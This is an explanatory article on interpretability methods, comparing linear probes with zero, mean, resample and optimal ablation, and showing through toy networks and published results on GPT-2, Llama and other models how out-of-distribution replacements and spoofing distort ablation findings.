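# Linear probes and ablation in neural networks: why they disagree about where information is, and how distribution shift distorts ablation

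## What do a linear probe and an ablation each measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, can be predicted from them. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the network and measure how much worse the output gets. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often use both methods to answer what sounds like the same question, where in the network a piece of information is, but the two can give different answers.

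Ablation came to machine learning from neuroscience. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same procedure to two image-recognition networks. Probing is more recent, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015 work on the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, then fitted probes to successive layers of an image classifier.

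### Activations, components and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. A language model, for instance, takes a text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. The many intermediate numbers a network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with the input, unlike the network's *weights*, which are multipliers fixed by training. A list of activations is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

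A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can remove. Examples from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) include a single neuron (one number in the list), an attention head, an entire layer, and a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many numbers).

Attention heads and layers are parts of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*.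 In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified a little, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer so far.

Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, meaning that it multiplies the stream vector by its own weights, computes something from the result, and adds that to the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information added by one layer stays in the stream until a later layer actively cancels it. But a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in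 a large one, and a component does not respond to directions that its weights multiply by zero. The stream at a given layer can therefore contain information that no later component reads, which Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing.

The *natural distribution* is the set of activations, and combinations of activations, that the network produces on ordinary inputs, together with how often each occurs. The definition includes combinations because two values can each be common and still never occur together.

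### What a probe's accuracy shows

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand inputs, records the activation $h$ at one chosen place, and labels each recording with the property of interest. The network itself stays frozen. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes the score

$$w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. Training the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ (a constant offset) that fit the labelled examples best. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out inputs, ones that played no part in the fitting. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of the network, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure.

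High held-out accuracy shows that a flat boundary through activation space separates inputs with the property from inputs without it, including inputs the probe wasn't trained on. Belinkov uses a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8 to show that an accuracy figure means little without a comparison. One comparison is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Another is the accuracy of the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which can be high. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random layers had already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

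A linear probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much information a layer contains. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of the image, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Layers cannot add information about the image that was missing from their input, so these layers had rearranged the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

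A failed linear probe also does not show that the information is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. Suppose a network encoded "plural" as two numbers with the same sign and "singular" as two numbers with opposite signs. The network would fully encode the property, but no choice of $w$ and $b$ could separate the two cases.

### What an ablation's effect shows

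Removal is a slightly misleading word for what happens in an ablation. The later layers need some number in every slot, so a researcher cannot leave a hole and has to put something else there. An *ablation* replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, lets the later layers compute from that value, and measures the change in the output. With $L$ for the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output is, the effect of ablating component $A$ is

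$$\Delta_A = L(\text{network with } A \text{ ablated}) - L(\text{intact network}),$$

averaged over many inputs. Some researchers compute the loss against the correct answers. Li and Janson prefer to compute it against the intact network's own predictions, since the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average, or its value on some other random input, and the result can depend heavily on which of these the researcher picks.

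The size of an ablation's effect shows how much worse the network, without retraining, does on the tested inputs when the substitute replaces the original activation.

Engineers also use "ablation" to mean removing a newly added module from a design to show that the module is worth including. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes that practice from ablation inspired by neuroscience, in which researchers disable part of a trained network to learn what that part contributes.

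### Four meanings of "the information is here"

When somebody reports that a network has information about plurality "in layer 12", the sentence can make any of four claims:

1. *Readable here.* A classifier can recover the property from the activation at this layer.
2. *Written here.* This component put the information into the stream.
3. *Read from here.* Some later component takes the information from this place and computes with it.
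4. *Needed.* The output gets worse without it.

A linear probe tests only the claim that the property is readable, and only whether it is readable by a weighted sum. It does not test the other three claims. In particular, a probe on the residual stream cannot identify which component wrote the property, because the stream is a sum of everything written to it up to that point. A jump in probe accuracy from just before a component to just after it is better evidence, but the component may only have converted information that was already there into a linear form.

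An ablation measures whether the network needs a component. It also gives evidence, though less clear, about whether later computations read from that component. If the output changes, some later computation must have responded to the component's value, because a component affects the output only through later computations. But most components carry several things at once, and the change in output alone does not show which of them mattered. If removing an attention head ruins the choice between "is" and "are", the head might have carried plurality, the position of the subject, or a constant that some later layer relies on. A small effect is also inconclusive, because a second component may supply the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss. To test more directly whether one component reads from another, researchers can use path patching, which Barez and colleagues describe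 as replacing the value on a single connection between two components and leaving every other connection alone.

Neither a probe nor an ablation alone can settle whether a component wrote the information, but combining them gives better evidence. Researchers can ablate the component, then train a new probe later in the residual stream to see whether the property has become harder to read.

Some of the four claims imply others. If the output needs the information from this place, something must read it there. Most of the other inferences between them fail. For example, a later component can read information that is not linearly readable, because an MLP can compute far more than a weighted sum.

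### An activation with three numbers

A toy network shows how the two methods come apart. It has to complete sentences with "is" or "are", and half of its sentences have plural subjects. At one layer its activation consists of three numbers:

- $h_1$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one;
- $h_2$ is an exact copy of $h_1$;
- $h_3$ is 5, whatever the sentence.

The next and last layer computes the score

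$$s = 4h_1 + 0h_2 + h_3 - 5$$

and gives "are" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A plural subject yields $s = 4$ and a probability of 98% for "are"; a singular subject yields $s = -4$ and 2%. With the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word, the intact network scores 0.02.

Now fit a probe to each number separately, and ablate each number by putting its average (0, 0 and 5) in its place.

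| Number | Role in the network | Probe accuracy | Rise in loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | carries the property, used | 100% | 0.67 |
| $h_2$ | carries the property, unused | 100% | 0 |
| $h_3$ | constant | 50% (chance) | 0 |

The probe cannot distinguish $h_1$, which the network uses, from $h_2$, the idle copy. Fitting one probe to all three numbers at once does not help, because the weights $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ all give the same perfect predictions. A training method that favours small weights will settle on the even split, which puts half of the probe's weight on the idle copy. The ablation does pick out $h_1$, but someone who saw only the ablation results might wrongly conclude that $h_2$ holds no information about the subject.

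Ablating $h_1$ also gives the clearest example of the disagreement. The network then performs at chance, assigning each word a probability of 50%, but a probe on the same ablated activation still decodes plurality perfectly from $h_2$.

Replacing the constant $h_3$ with 0 instead of 5 lowers the score by 5 for every sentence. The network then favours "is" even after plural subjects, and the loss rises by 0.64, almost as much as for $h_1$, although $h_3$ never carried any information about the sentence. Arora warns in *The Hittite problem* that this can happen in real networks, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers will respond to a vector of zeros, and a network may well encode "no information" as something other than zero.

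The formula shows that the last layer does not use $h_2$. In a real transformer, whether later layers use a given activation depends on the weights of all those layers, and researchers have to infer it from experiments.

### The assumption behind each method

Inferring how a network works from a probe's accuracy requires the extra premise that the network uses the information the probe can read. Belinkov observes that early work largely took this for granted. The premise has some support when the probe is linear, because transformer components also begin by taking weighted sums of the stream, so a later component could extract whatever a linear probe can in the same way. But this shows only that a component could extract the information, as Arora also points out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell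 a word into a pond. Because the ripples depend on the letters, one might work out the word from them with good enough instruments, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

Ablation instead relies on the rest of the network behaving normally after the removal. Barez and colleagues define the intervention as replacing the chosen activations while "the remaining computation proceeds normally". Every later layer does apply the same weights and formulas as before, but its input may be unlike what it normally receives. The toy network's natural distribution contains only two activations, $(1, 1, 5)$ and $(-1, -1, 5)$. Ablating $h_1$ produces $(0, 1, 5)$ and $(0, -1, 5)$, which no sentence produces.

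Changing $h_2$ does not affect the toy network's output, because the last layer is a weighted sum that gives $h_2$ no weight. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows algebraically that in a real network, changing the stream at one layer also changes the outputs of later layers. In general, no simple rule predicts how, because MLPs and the rescaling steps between layers are non-linear. The measured effect of an ablation can therefore combine the loss of the information with the response of later layers to activations outside the natural distribution. Li and Janson point out that such activations did not occur during training, so nothing in training ensured that they would lead to reasonable predictions.

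## How much does the result depend on what replaces the component?

The replacement value determines what unfamiliar activations the later layers receive. In GPT-2 small, replacing a typical component's activation with zero does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

### Six ways to replace an activation

Let $A(x)$ be component $A$'s normal activation on input $x$, $M(x)$ the intact network's output, and $M(x;a)$ its output when $a$ replaces $A(x)$. An ablation method is a rule for choosing $a$. In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are independently drawn random inputs.

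| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the network do if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | How does it do if the component no longer varies with the input? |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | How does it do if the component describes some other input? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched input that differs in a chosen respect | How much does the output depend, through this component, on that respect? |
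| Gaussian noise | $A(x)+Z$, where $Z$ is random noise with mean zero | How does it do if the component's value is blurred? |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M(X;a),M(X))]$ | How well can it do if the component carries no information about the input? |

Zero and mean ablation treat the constant part of an activation differently. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average $\mu$ and an input-dependent deviation $\delta(x)$, so that $A(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

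Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with the one the network computes on another chosen input. Much of this work uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The matched prompt has the same wording but different, random names, so the replacement changes the names but not the grammar. However, researchers have to write matched prompts for every new task, and for many things a language model does, there may be no suitable ones. A variant, counterfactual-mean ablation, uses the average activation over matched prompts.

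Researchers often add Gaussian noise to the vectors of particular input tokens rather than to a component deeper in the network. The noise commonly has a standard deviation three times the usual value for those vectors.

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks.

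Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation and adding noise remove only some of the information, because a prompt with new names keeps the old prompt's wording and a noisy activation still resembles the original. Mean ablation can also leak information if the mean is computed separately at each position. IOI prompts differ in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson pooled the late positions to avoid this.

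### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can damage the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the original activation carried and later layers use. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The replacement may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components carry, so that later layers compute from a combination that never came up in training.

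The "is"/"are" network from the previous section gives a numerical example of this difference. In that network, $h_1$ carries to the last layer whether the subject is plural. Replacing $h_1$ with its mean raised the loss by 0.67. The network then gave each word a probability of 50%, which is the best guess without this information, so the replacement counts as deletion.

Resample ablation instead gives $h_1$ the value it has on another, randomly chosen sentence. Half of the time that value is right, and the loss stays at 0.02. The other half of the time it is wrong, and the network gives the right word a probability of only 2%, for a loss of 4.02. On average the loss rises by 2.00, about three times as much as under mean ablation, although both replacements remove the same information. The extra 1.33 comes from confident wrong answers. Li and Janson describe a classifier that assigns probability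 1 to its answers. Deletion raises its loss by $\log 2$, about 0.69, while inserting the activation from the other class makes its loss infinite.

Spoofing differs from leaving the natural distribution. Changing the idle copy $h_2$ takes the network outside that distribution but does no harm, while an ordinary activation can still give the network wrong information about its input. This is why Li and Janson prefer their distinction to the usual worry about unfamiliar activations. They argue that the neurons of a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any internal intervention leaves the natural distribution, and knowing that it does so doesn't show how far to trust a given measurement.

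### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest loss gap

Li and Janson's loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact network's predictions, is zero for the intact network itself. The effect of an ablation, which they call the ablation loss gap, is therefore just the ablated network's average loss. For a constant replacement $a$ it is

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\left[L(M(X;a),M(X))\right].$$

Now take any total ablation, and let $R$ be its replacement, which may be random but is independent of the input. Its loss gap is

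$$\Delta_R=\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]\;\ge\;\min_a g(a)=g(a^*)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The equality on the left relies on $R$ being independent of the input. The inputs that receive a particular value $a$ are then a fair sample of all inputs, so their average loss is $g(a)$. The inequality holds because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest number being averaged.

So no total ablation can have a smaller gap than the optimal one. Neither $R$ nor $a^*$ carries any information about the input, so both delete everything the component carried. The loss of information therefore cannot explain any excess of $\Delta_R$ over $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, which Li and Janson attribute entirely to spoofing. In the "is"/"are" network, the whole rise of 0.64 from setting the constant $h_3$ to 0 is spoofing, because the optimal constant, 5, causes no rise.

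The optimal gap can include some spoofing as well as deletion. If every value a component can take strongly indicates a particular kind of input, no constant is neutral, and even $a^*$ causes a little spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge this, and also that a fitted constant might activate a mechanism the network did not previously use for the task (a hidden pathway). They think hidden pathways are unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

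The mean is the best constant to substitute for a component's output if everything downstream is linear and the loss is squared error. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose a component outputs $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and the only unit that uses this output computes its absolute value. The unit always outputs 1, so replacing the component's output with either $+1$ or $-1$ would change nothing. Mean ablation replaces it with 0, a value the component never outputs, and changes the unit's output from 1 to 0 on every input.

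### How large the excess is in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured the loss gap of all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task under six kinds of ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual-mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
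| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By the argument above, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the effect that zero ablation measures for the median component, compared with about 82% for resample ablation and 67% for mean ablation. The share for zero ablation is this high even though Li and Janson did not ablate the padding token at the start of every prompt, which attention heads often read from when nothing else in the text is relevant.

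Inflated gaps would matter less if every component's gap grew by the same factor, since researchers could still tell which components matter most. The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on that order, with 1 meaning that they rank all 156 components identically. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its matched prompts produce few contradictions, and zero ablation agrees with it least. But counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth, because it must still cause some spoofing. Its gap for the median component is slightly larger than the optimal one, even though it leaves more of the information in place.

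They also tested Gaussian noise in causal tracing, a procedure for finding where a model retrieves facts such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. A researcher corrupts the tokens that name the subject, then restores the original activation of one part of the network and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability comes back. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%.

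The two corruptions also gave different maps, with noise reducing the contrast between layers that matter and layers that hardly do. At the last token, the best group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered 42.6% of the probability lost to the optimal constant, while the best group under noise recovered only 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

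### When the component is a constant

Suppose a component outputs $c=5$ on every input, and the next unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x+c-4),$$

where $x$ comes from elsewhere in the network and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $x$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the unit outputs 1, 2, 3 or 4. With $c$ set to zero, it outputs 0 in all four cases. The output no longer depends on $x$, although nobody touched $x$, and someone who saw only this result would probably conclude that the component carries the information that is in fact in $x$. The component's mean is 5, so mean ablation changes nothing, which is correct for a component that carries no information about the input. Zero ablation isn't wrong that the network needs the component. It needs a number near 5 in that slot, and any part that always supplied one would do.

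Large language models contain such constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of Meta's Llama 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a short sentence produced at most four activations, out of about 40,000, that were far larger than the rest. The largest was around 2,600, against a median size of 0.2. These activations always appeared at the same two places in the vector, and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Their values also hardly varied. Over 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, whereas an activation of median size had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

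Sun and colleagues then replaced these few massive activations at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On Wikipedia text, the intact 7B model had a perplexity of 5.47. Setting the massive activations to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their means left both measures unchanged. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with means. As a control, the team zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations. This had no effect, but those activations are already close to zero, so zeroing hardly changes them.

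In the layers after the constants appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that hold them, and the heads copy nearly the same amount from those tokens into the residual stream each time. Zeroing the constants therefore disrupts attention at every later layer, including in heads that carry information about the text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

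| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean was harmless in all of these models, but the effect of replacing them with zero ranged from nothing to total collapse. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell beforehand which models zeroing would damage. The damage tends to be worse in models where the massive activations appear suddenly in the first few layers and vanish suddenly in the last few, but there are exceptions. A researcher can't assume that zero is neutral in an unfamiliar model just because it was neutral in another.

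### Circuit scores, and what counts as the task

In many studies, researchers ablate almost all of a network to test a proposed *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that they believe performs a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the performance survives. The best-known circuit is the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers reported that it preserves 87% of the network's logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one.

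Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much that figure owes to the method. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to cut whole components or single connections;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
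- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

The IOI score changed with the choices that Miller and colleagues varied. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it considerably. In the version that best matches what the circuit's discoverers had claimed, the median was well over 100%, which means that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Scores for single prompts varied so widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, that an average near 100% is weak evidence that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on a given prompt.

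Li and Janson's work suggests that spoofing explains part of this. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, they found circuits no larger than the hand-built IOI circuit that had about 84% less loss, so the hand-built circuit looked poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They conclude that the analysts had found most of the right parts, but false information from the ablated components had hidden this. The comparison isn't entirely even, because optimal ablation fits its constants to each circuit, which helps lower any circuit's loss.

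But better measurement would not remove every disagreement, because two ablations can test the circuit on different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the output doesn't change and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes the connection, because removing the positions breaks the program.

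This had already distorted a comparison of methods. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when judging three search algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation, and the algorithms seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues had all three search over connections and scored them against the resample-ablation circuit instead. Each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

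They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." The next word in every IOI prompt is a name, so an average over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation over those prompts therefore isolates the choice between the two names. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name comes next, so a circuit that still performs the task under zero ablation has to include the components that produce it. An average over ordinary web text would not preserve that information either, so replacing a component with that average would act more like zero ablation in this respect.

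This doesn't make the choice of replacement arbitrary. In the online discussion of this work, a reader objected that a clearly stated question has a correct ablation, and the team agreed that this was their point. Their view is compatible with Li and Janson's proof, which identifies a unique best method for one question: how well could this network do on these inputs without the information in this component? If the question is instead how the network comes to expect a name at all, a constant fitted to IOI prompts would hide the answer.

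### When zero and mean ablation point to different heads

Changing the replacement value can also remove a finding altogether. In 2026, a hobbyist looked for the attention head behind one learned feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a direction in the residual stream that responds when a phrase repeats. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6, and the hobbyist drafted a write-up of a one-head circuit. But mean ablation of head 3 raised the activity by 7%. The largest effect under mean ablation was a 14% rise from head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation. For another feature, ablating head 6 caused a drop of about 30% under both methods. These results come from one layer of one model, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

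Sometimes the result changes because a programming mistake puts the replacement in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer computes its own block of 64 numbers, and a matrix called the output projection then mixes the blocks. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's block before the mixing with zeroing the same 64 positions after it. The second version is easy to code by accident, but after the mixing every position contains contributions from all 12 heads. On a copying task, the effects of the two versions were essentially uncorrelated across heads ($r=0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

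### Conclusions that survive a change of method

In other studies, zero and mean ablation have agreed well. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the five attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing five randomly chosen heads lowered it by about 6%.

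Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean ablation on circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They extracted circuits once from whole heads and MLPs and once from single neurons, then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With zero ablation, removing a task's own head-and-MLP circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. With mean ablation, the differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points, which supports the same conclusion that only the neuron circuits are specific to their tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for head-and-MLP circuits and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits, depending on how the neuron circuits were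 found.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and tested the model on others. For Qwen2.5-32B, they tried three kinds of replacement. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks from the same domain and, in brackets, on tasks from different domains.

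| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

In every row and under every method, the damage is larger within the domain than outside it, so the claim of separate neurons does not depend on the replacement. The choice of replacement changes the size of the damage by a factor of up to eight. It also changes which domain is damaged more, since formal reasoning is damaged more than language under mean ablation but less under zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation does the most damage because each matched input in this study has the opposite correct answer. Han and colleagues call it "actively misleading" for that reason, and in Li and Janson's terms much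 of its effect is spoofing.

The results that held up in the last two studies were comparisons between two sets of neurons or components ablated in the same way. Some of the spoofing probably affects both sets and cancels out in the comparison, but it doesn't cancel out when a study measures the size of a single component's effect. Mean ablation does not always give a clearer comparison than zero ablation. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers ablated the heads they had linked to reasoning or a comparison set, and they used zero ablation instead.

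Agreement between zero and mean ablation shows that the constant part of the activation made little difference, not that either method is free of spoofing. In Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 small, a typical component's gap under mean ablation was three times its gap under optimal ablation.

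## How can an unfamiliar activation lead to a wrong conclusion?

Resample ablation can take a network outside its natural distribution, even though it uses only values that the component really takes. Later layers combine the replacement with the activations of the other components, which still reflect the original input, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

### Two copies that always agree

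Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, both equal $x$, which is $+1$ for half of all inputs and $-1$ for the rest. The network's output is

$$y=b-3\,\text{ReLU}(|a-b|-1).$$

On ordinary inputs $a$ and $b$ agree, so the ReLU term is zero and the output is just $b$. The component $a$ never matters.

A researcher who resamples $a$ will still find an effect. Half of the time, the value from the other input is the same and the output doesn't change. The other half of the time, $a$ and $b$ differ by 2, so the ReLU term equals 1 and the output falls by 3, from $+1$ to $-2$ or from $-1$ to $-4$. If the sign of the output is the network's answer, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

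Mean ablation sets $a$ to 0. The difference between $a$ and $b$ is then 1, so the ReLU term stays at zero and the output does not change. Mean ablation therefore leads to the correct conclusion, although $a$ is otherwise never 0. Resample ablation uses values that $a$ regularly takes, but it leads to the wrong conclusion.

If the ReLU contained $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, mean ablation and optimal ablation would also go wrong, because no constant is within $\tfrac12$ of both $+1$ and $-1$.

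A linear probe doesn't reveal the mistake, because it can decode $x$ perfectly from $a$. The probe and resample ablation results therefore both misleadingly suggest that $a$ matters. Resampling $a$ and $b$ together from the same other input avoids the conflict. The later computation then receives a pair of values that occurs without ablation, and returns the normal output for that other input.

### Why swapping one coordinate leaves the natural distribution

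Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version of the argument in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ into $(0,r)$ produces $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge. No swap can land further away, because neither coordinate can exceed $r$.

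If the natural activations cover the disc evenly, resample ablation of one coordinate, which is a random swap, lands outside the disc only about 9% of the time. Mean ablation moves the coordinate to the middle, so the activation always stays inside the disc. But if the natural activations form a ring or a narrow, tilted ellipse, mean ablation can land outside them.

Grant and colleagues also prove that swaps between natural activations always stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting with one natural activation and replacing its coordinates one at a time with values copied from other natural activations. If no copy ever leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it too. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel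 to the axes meets this condition. A ball fails, and so does the same box after a slight rotation.

Neurons in a real layer are strongly correlated, so their natural activations are very unlikely to form such a box. But the proof doesn't show how far a typical intervention moves an activation.

### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues call this kind of distribution shift *divergence*, and they measured it for three methods that researchers use to alter activations:

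- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, in order to move an activation from one class to the other. The team tested it at every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 texts and four token positions.
- *Sparse autoencoders* are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The team compared 2,000 rewritten activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
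- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space such that copying an activation's value along it from one input to another changes the output as intended. The team took 1,000 altered activations from an earlier DAS experiment on a Llama-based model.

They compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so they subtracted the distance between such samples as a baseline. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

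Mean-difference patching produced activations that diverged from natural ones, even though it changed the model's answers as intended with high accuracy. The expected output is therefore no evidence that the patched activation was natural. Grant and colleagues add that their measurements don't refute the studies that used these methods, because some divergence is harmless.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

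Divergence is *harmless* when it has no bearing on the claim that the researcher wants to make. The simplest case is a change in a direction that later layers ignore. For instance, a layer with the weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

responds only to the difference between its two inputs. Adding $(1,1)$ to an activation can take it far from anything natural, but $W(1,1)^\top=0$, so the layer's output stays the same. A change among negative numbers just before a ReLU is harmless for the same reason, since the ReLU turns all of them into zero.

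Some divergence is harmless even in directions that later layers use. Suppose the next layer responds only to the sign of $b$, and $b$ is near 1 when another number $a$ is low and near 3 when $a$ is high. Copying $b=1$ into an activation with a high $a$ creates a combination that never otherwise occurs, but $b$ is still positive, so the output is normal.

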